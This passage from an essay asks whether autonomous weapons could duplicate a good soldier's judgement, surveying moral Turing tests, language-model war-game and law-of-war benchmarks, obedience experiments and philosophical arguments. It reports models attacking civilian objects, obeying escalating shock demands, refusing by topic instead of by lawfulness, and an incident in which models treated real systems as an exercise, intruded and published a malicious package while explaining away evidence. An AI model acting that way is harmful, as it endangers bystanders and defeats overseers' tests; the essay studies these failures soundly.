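Heller is right that an army choosing between a weapon and its troops should not assume its soldiers are ideal. But it should also consider how they would behave if it spent some of the weapon's budget on them. The brigade in Iraq seems to have improved after little more than an hour of discussion led by its own officers.

The claim that no machine can duplicate the decision to kill is about the good soldier, who may be far from average. A machine could do better than an angry, exhausted unit and still shoot people whom Scharre's team would have spared. Individuals differ in ways that an average does not show. Most of the soldiers in the 2006 survey did not admit to hitting anyone or breaking anything, and some of Holbrook's participants ignored the robot when it was wrong.

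Examples of soldiers who decided well are not enough to show that good soldiers have an ability machines would have to match. If a hundred people guess, some will be right by chance, and it is easy to credit them with good judgement afterwards. Carlson may have had better judgement than Rogers, or he may have had less to deal with that morning. To show that the ability exists, researchers would have to pick out good soldiers beforehand, by their training or reputation, and then find that they go on making better decisions than others. None of the evidence from Iraq, Korea or the laboratory comes from such a test.

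The record of strikes that people approve on a machine's recommendation is even harder to use as evidence of human judgment. An officer who accepts a correct target after 45 seconds may have contributed nothing to the choice, and the software is partly responsible if the target is wrong. Holbrook's participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, and those trials can't distinguish people who reconsidered from people who just felt relieved.

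An officer is still using his own judgement if he studies the picture and sometimes refuses a strike because of what he sees. If he approves every strike, a court could still try him for the result, but his reasons make no difference to who dies. If Vallor is right about moral deskilling, such an officer may eventually lose the ability to judge for himself.

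## What tests and arguments could show about a machine's decision to kill

A machine would be much easier to test beforehand than a good soldier, because it can repeat the same scenario ten thousand times without tiring or remembering earlier attempts. A long run of good decisions would be strong evidence about how it behaves, much weaker evidence about its reasons, and almost no evidence about whether it has the standing to make such decisions.

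### Passing for a good soldier

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a human's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts that Colin Allen and colleagues adapted the idea to ethics in 2000. A machine passes their Moral Turing Test if nobody can distinguish its moral judgements from human ones. Anne Gerdes, of the University of Southern Denmark, has suggested a Moral Military Turing Test for robots in war. An army could run one by showing experienced officers decisions to fire or hold fire, with the reason for each, and asking them which decisions a soldier had made.

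A test based on imitation rewards machines for copying human faults. If tired soldiers sometimes fire on a car that brakes too late, a machine that did the same would pass, while one that never did might be identified as a machine. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, therefore think this standard is too low. They prefer a comparative test, in which judges decide which of two agents acts more morally across a range of situations. This would suit Heller, because a machine could win without resembling a soldier. But the judges have to be able to recognise the better decision. Officers who agree about a hospital may still disagree about the German enjoying the sun at Anzio, and then nobody can mark the machine's answer right or wrong.

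Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept a test of behaviour because behaviour is also all we have to judge people by. But they doubt that a machine could pass in every situation. Its designers would have to describe the situation and the relevant moral rules, and since no description is complete, critics could always find a case the designers had not allowed for. This objection applies mainly to machines that reason from explicit rules, because learning systems depend less on their designers' descriptions. Soldiers also meet cases their training did not cover. Still, passing a test on one kind of mission is weak evidence that a machine would pass on another.

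### People and language models compared

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified Moral Turing Test in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified moral Turing test* (2024). They showed 299 American adults pairs of passages, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4, explaining whether some act was wrong and why. The model did well on the comparative test, in which participants who did not know who had written the passages rated the model's higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. Once the researchers revealed that a computer had written half of the passages, participants could pick those out more often than by chance, so the model failed the imitation test. This may be because its answers seemed too good.

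A 2025 follow-up by Danica Dillion and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, made a tougher comparison, between GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas and the advice in The New York Times' ethics column. Americans rated the model's advice slightly higher. But both experiments measured how readers responded to writing. A well-written passage can defend a bad decision, and a soldier doesn't have to persuade anyone before firing.

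*Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested something closer to what a decision to kill requires: whether models could pick out the morally important features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a clear conclusion and notice what further information they needed. On published cases, the models generally did better than members of the public. On new cases, written so that the important facts lay among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than the public. Models have improved since, but the result suggests that tests using published dilemmas can overstate a model's ability, because the writer of a dilemma has already left out whatever doesn't matter. A soldier has to find the important facts first, as someone on the mountainside did by noticing that the girl kept glancing at the soldiers.

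Other experiments have found differences that a comparison of averages would hide. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a weapon's software had this bias, "Should I fire?" and "Should I hold fire?" could lead to opposite decisions about the same child.

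*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models agree closely with people's average preferences about whom a driverless car should spare, but where people are divided, the models choose the majority's option almost every time. Their agreement with people also varies with the language of the question. Suppose 60 in 100 good officers would let a suspected scout go and 40 would shoot. A machine that always let suspected scouts go would match the typical officer, but an enemy who noticed could rely on its scouts being spared. Whether always making the same choice makes the machine worse depends on whether the officers' disagreement reflects something real about the cases or only noise.

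### War games and simulated battles

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by OpenAI's models in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the results. Those models are now several generations old, but the finding shows why an army should not assume that a machine will act like a good officer because it has been given a description of one.

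Later games are more alarming but harder to interpret. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) reports that a researcher had three widely used models play against one another and saw little sign of horror at nuclear war. No people played the same games, so the 95 per cent figure cannot be compared with human choices. A national leader's decision about nuclear war also differs a good deal from a soldier's decision whether to kill one person.

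*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions closer to a targeting officer's. It gave nine language models 136 problems based on real wars since 1945, including cases with human shields and protected buildings, and measured how often each model's recommendation was lawful when the law restricted its options.

| Model | Lawful recommendations | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
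| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Llama-3.2-3B is small enough to run on a laptop, which matters because a weapon that is out of contact must carry its own computer. Compressing the model further to save memory reduced its score to 7.5 per cent. Every model made better tactical decisions in open desert than in cities. Models that named the relevant legal limit more often also broke the law less, so the main problem seems to have been failing to identify the limit rather than disregarding it.

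Three language models marked the answers using checklists written by military lawyers, and two of those models were also the top scorers, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. No soldiers took the test, so we don't know whether an officer would score above or below 92 per cent. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) also found large differences among 21 models on 519 questions drawn from American military law and ethics rules.

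A model's conduct can also change during a mission. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models that have since been superseded. Every model attacked civilian objects at some point. On a scale made for the study, the average harm to civilians that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test made up of single decisions would miss this increase.

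### DARPA's attempts to measure moral conduct

The Pentagon's research agency has paid for two kinds of test. Its In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which good experts disagree, such as which casualties to treat first. Where there is no agreed answer, a machine can at least decide as a particular trusted person would. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes steering language models towards traits such as high or low risk aversion. In one case, a medic with six casualties could treat only three and had to leave the others to an inexperienced soldier. A later paper from the programme, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), applied the same idea to buying insurance.

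The approach offers one answer to the problem of the German at Anzio, although neither study concerns killing. An army could choose an officer whose judgement it trusted and test whether the machine decided as that officer would. Someone would still have to choose the officer, and the machine would share any flaws in that officer's judgement.

DARPA also funded a benchmark that, like its ASIMOV programme, rates situations by ethical difficulty. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) broke five general principles for responsible AI into 135 things a computer could check in a simulation. They then sent a simulated drone to find and mark military objects, such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded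 that nobody should use it where civilians were likely to be present.

The failure is less surprising than it sounds, because none of the conditions for marking an object concerned bystanders. The drone only had to recognise the object with enough confidence, from several angles and in consecutive frames. The benchmark still revealed a problem that a recognition test would have missed, since the drone identified the civilians correctly but their presence had no effect on what it marked.

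Diller and colleagues' measure of ethical difficulty is less convincing. It depends on factors such as rain, fog, altitude and the number of bystanders. The scale runs from finding an object in an open field on a clear day to finding one among clutter in the rain, so a girl in plain view on a bare hillside could count as an easy case. Users can change the factors, but they would first have to know what made her case hard.

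### Refusing unlawful orders

Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, so a machine that duplicated a good soldier's conduct would have to refuse them too. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight language models 322 requests that violated the ICRC's 161 rules of customary law. The models refused most of them, but less reliably when a request used technical language or asked for computer code. This gap is serious because a criminal order in a real headquarters is more likely to be worded as a routine technical task than as an open request for a war crime.

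Refusing is not always a sign of good judgement either. In Li and colleagues' test, the three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. Although the researchers had replaced the countries' names with labels such as "Nation A", the models had apparently recognised the conflict. They were responding at least partly to the subject rather than to the lawfulness of the request. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes a related fault, in which models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. Such a model might refuse to help villagers slip past an illegal blockade.

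Pressure makes refusal harder. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapts Stanley Milgram's 1960s study, in which 65 per cent of participants gave a stranger what they believed was the highest electric shock. Eleven openly available language models played the participant. A scripted experimenter told them to press twelve buttons in order, each for a stronger shock than the last, and answered refusals with up to five increasingly insistent demands. Over 2,640 runs, most models reached or came close to the last button, often while expressing distress.

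Some of this obedience came from the surrounding software. The model had to begin each answer with a fixed word for pressing or refusing. Refusals broke this format more often than agreements did, and when an answer broke it, the software discarded the answer and asked again. The model sometimes then complied. Models were also more likely to continue when their earlier comments were removed from the record. A military system that repeated rejected orders, or deleted objections to save memory, could turn a machine that refuses into one that obeys without anyone intending it.

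However, the comparison with Milgram's participants is shaky. His experiment is famous, so a model trained on descriptions of it may have recognised the situation. If it did, it had good reason to think no one was in pain.

### When a machine takes reality for an exercise

A test of conduct is useful only if the machine behaves in the field as it did in the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that cast doubt on whether machines will do so. Its models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies and had been told they had no internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave them access, and they broke into real systems.

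In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

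The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but tended to explain it away once it was pursuing its task. Anthropic also found that a reminder of the exercise's limits immediately before the next step stopped the model in 90 per cent of replays, but a reminder three steps earlier stopped it in only 40 per cent. A weapon with the same tendency might correctly identify a wedding party in a test, then treat the guests as part of an enemy deception an hour into a mission.

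Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem because none included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. The company then built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A machine that shoots a simulated child might also shoot a real one, or it might have detected that the child was not real. Testers therefore need simulations that a machine cannot distinguish from war, and these get harder to build as machines get better at detecting flaws.

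### How many trials would be enough

Suppose an army wants a weapon to guard mountain roads. Its testers draw cases at random from records of past encounters, and a panel of officers agrees on the right decision in each. The weapon handles 3,000 independent cases without an error. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 1 in 1,000. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

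This is a good result, but the weapon could still make up to about 100 errors in 100,000 decisions. The testers must also include enough cases in which the weapon should fire, and count wrongful firings and failures to fire separately, because otherwise a weapon that never fired could pass the test.

Comparing the weapon with soldiers takes a different calculation. Say that soldiers decide wrongly in 2 per cent of cases and the weapon in 1 per cent. The testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and will accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of decisions they need from each group is about

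(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

A large army could collect 2,300 decisions from soldiers in exercises, although it could not make the soldiers fear for their lives. Getting correct verdicts from the panel would be harder. If the panel is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a weapon that always agreed with it would also be wrong in 2 per cent, and a better weapon would appear to make a mistake whenever it correctly disagreed with the panel.

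Rare cases are a bigger problem than any of this. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 resembles the girl with the goats, and that the weapon would shoot the child every time but make no other errors. The table shows what a test without errors would prove and how likely the test is to include at least one such child.

| Random trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Chance that the trials include such a child |
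|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | about 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 95% |

This weapon would pass the 3,000-case test about three times in four. Its true overall error rate would be low, but all its errors would involve children.

Testers who know about child scouts can and should add a separate set of such cases. But they know about them because soldiers like Scharre have described them, and the next unusual case may not have been described yet. Generating more variations by computer helps less than the number of trials might lead one to expect. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations, each with 100 changes of light and weather, and the weapon's mistakes depend mainly on the situation, the test provides little more information than 30 independent trials. And once an enemy starts exploiting the gaps, the cases in the field will stop resembling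 the sample.

Soldiers also face new situations, and armies don't require them to pass 3,000 trials first. Armies trust them partly because everyone has long experience of how people behave in unexpected situations. No one has comparable experience with a new weapon, though years of service on similar missions could provide some. Until then, a clean test record supports using the weapon in conditions that resemble the tests, such as against missiles at sea, but gives much weaker support for using it in a village.

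### Changing one fact at a time

Testers can check whether a machine has the right reasons by changing one fact and seeing whether its decision changes. If the weapon spares the girl because she is a child, it should also spare a tall child and be ready to fire at a short man aiming a mortar. Changing the colour of her coat should make no difference. A weapon that follows the height rule would soon fail these tests. A weapon that had learned to associate goats with civilians would also fail once the testers removed the goats or placed them with a gunner.

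*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* found that when small changes in wording reversed the moral meaning of a situation, people changed their ratings much more than the models did, although the models had matched people well on the original wording. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models reached verdicts like people's but gave different accounts of the motives behind an act. In both studies, the models' agreement with people about right and wrong had hidden a difference in how they reached those judgments.

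Anthropic used the same method on its incidents by editing the record and replaying it. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which its output acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation did not explain what it did. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

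Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour, like the sociopathic soldier's, depended much more on permission than on whether anyone real might suffer.

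Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, could check whether the fact that seems to matter actually causes the decision. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used 73 pairs of sentences that differed in a morally important detail. In all 14 models tested, copying the output of certain internal components from one version into the other shifted the moral answer. Because those components might respond to social rules in general, or just to words that often appear in moral discussions, the study also included comparison sentences about rules that are barely moral. A weapon would need the same check to show whether an internal signal for "child" responds to children or to anything small.

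Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to certify a weapon. Anthropic studied Mythos 5 with one that translates this activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the company found signs that the model internally represented them as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's translations sometimes include made-up details.

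A machine's reasons are in one respect easier to study than a soldier's, because researchers can put the machine in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail each time. Nobody could rerun Orwell's encounter to see whether he would have fired if the running man had not been holding up his trousers. With enough changes, researchers could show that the child's interests reliably count against firing, count for more when the harm is greater, and are outweighed when many other lives are at stake. On Semler's account, that would be good evidence that the machine acts for moral reasons. Véliz and others who think moral understanding requires experience would accept the results but reject that conclusion. Such experiments can't settle the disagreement, because a machine with experiences and one without could respond identically to every change.

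### The Turing Triage Test

*Can machines be people?* (Sparrow, 2012) discusses a test for moral standing that Sparrow first published in 2004. In the test, a fire leaves a hospital with only enough power to keep one of two patients alive, and the senior doctor has to choose between them. Later, the hospital's AI, which advises on diagnoses, begins to drain the power that the surviving patient needs. The doctor can switch it off, which will destroy it, or let the patient die. The AI begs to be kept running. According to Sparrow, a machine will have the moral standing of a person when this choice is about as difficult a dilemma as the choice between the patients.

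Sparrow requires that a reasonable person in the doctor's place would face a real dilemma and might be haunted by it for years. The doctor's feeling torn isn't enough, because people readily attribute feelings to robot toys, and a well-designed machine could exploit that. Sparrow admits that this requirement keeps the test from working as an experiment, since deciding whether it is reasonable to grieve for the machine already means deciding whether the machine has moral standing. The test still makes clear that anyone who calls a machine a person must accept that it could sometimes be right to let a human being die to save the machine.

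Sparrow doubts that any machine could pass such a test, because he thinks our ideas of death, grief and remorse depend on the faces, voices and bodies of creatures like us. A critic could call this a prejudice against unfamiliar minds. Sparrow replies that he is asking what people could seriously mean by calling a machine a person, regardless of how they feel about it. That reply is reasonable for today's machines, but people who had lived with talking machines for two generations might seriously mean it when they called one a person.

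The test also covers only part of what makes a soldier accountable. A newborn baby would pass, because choosing between the baby and an adult patient would be a terrible dilemma, but a baby cannot be held responsible for anything. Passing would show that a machine had something to lose. To duplicate a soldier's standing, the machine would also have to understand an accusation, give an honest account of what it did and accept the blame. The Gradient's punishable robots would have some of those abilities but would lack what Sparrow's test is meant to detect.

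Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They start from the same assumptions about just war as Sparrow, rather than simply adding up lives saved. If they are right, a weapon can be permissible even if it fails the Turing Triage Test, whereas on Sparrow's view no record of accurate shooting makes up for failing it.

### A dilemma for the human element

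Anyone who believes in the human element has to say whether it affects whom soldiers shoot and whom they spare. If it does, machines that lack it will sooner or later behave differently from good soldiers, and testers can look for the difference. If it doesn't, the same people would be killed and spared with or without it, and only a moral argument can show that it matters.

Tests can check whether compassion makes soldiers slower to fire, and whether frightened people's faces mean something only to someone who has been afraid. Sparrow's argument about the relation of respect between enemies is not testable. A critic can hold both kinds of view. But a critic who predicts that machines will kill the wrong people, and then responds to a good test result by saying that accuracy was never the point, has abandoned the prediction and should say so.

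An officer might reasonably say that the human element appears only in cases like the girl's, which a test of 3,000 decisions would probably miss. For her claim to be tested, she has to describe some of those cases in advance so that testers can build them. If she can identify them only after a machine has failed, her claim can be used to explain any failure but not to predict one.

The element could also affect conduct that a test of the weapon would not record. Vallor expects soldiers to lose the skill to supervise machines, and a murderous government would no longer need soldiers' cooperation. Both claims concern who lives and dies, so evidence can bear on them, but it would have to come from how armies and governments behave over many years.

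### The perfect duplicate

A thought experiment can assume a machine that always acts as the best officer in the army would, even in cases nobody foresaw. Such a machine would let the girl walk away with her radio. No series of trials could establish that a real machine was like this, but the assumption removes every worry about accuracy. The remaining question is whether anything is wrong when the machine kills someone the best officer would also have killed.

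A defender of the human element can answer with the example of the letter a commander writes to a dead soldier's parents. Suppose that a machine writes the letter instead, in exactly the words the commander would have chosen. Parents who found out would feel that they had been denied something, even if they knew the words were the same. They were owed the attention of someone who had sent their son to fight and could be sorry that he was dead. On this view, a person whom the army is about to kill has at least as strong a claim to someone's attention, and a machine that makes the right decision doesn't meet that claim, because no one has faced what the decision means.

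The other side can ask what the dead man has lost. The parents can value who wrote the letter they receive, but the man is killed by a missile, and in this example the officer would have fired the same missile at the same moment. If the complaint is that someone should have thought about him, a commander could do so before switching the machine on, or read about his life afterwards. If neither would be enough, the defender has to explain how the man would benefit from an officer thinking about him for a few seconds, especially while deciding to kill him.

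The defender can also reply that the best officer does more than choose targets. She argues against a bad plan, reports a comrade's crime, resigns if she has to, and can answer to the relatives for what she did. A machine that matches only her choice of targets doesn't always act as she would. But if it also did all of those other things, and meant them, it would be hard to say what it still lacked, except perhaps experience and a life of its own to lose. It might then pass the Turing Triage Test, and it would be another officer, so using it would not spare the army from risking one.

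The comparison so far has been with the best officer, who makes no more mistakes than the machine. If she were always available, choosing her over the machine would cause no extra wrongful deaths, so even a weak reason for preferring a human being would be enough. But no army has enough officers like her. If the officers it does have would wrongly kill 20 people in every 1,000 decisions, and the machine none, then preferring the officers would kill those 20 people. Their objections should count for more than those of anyone whom both the officers and the machine would rightly have killed.
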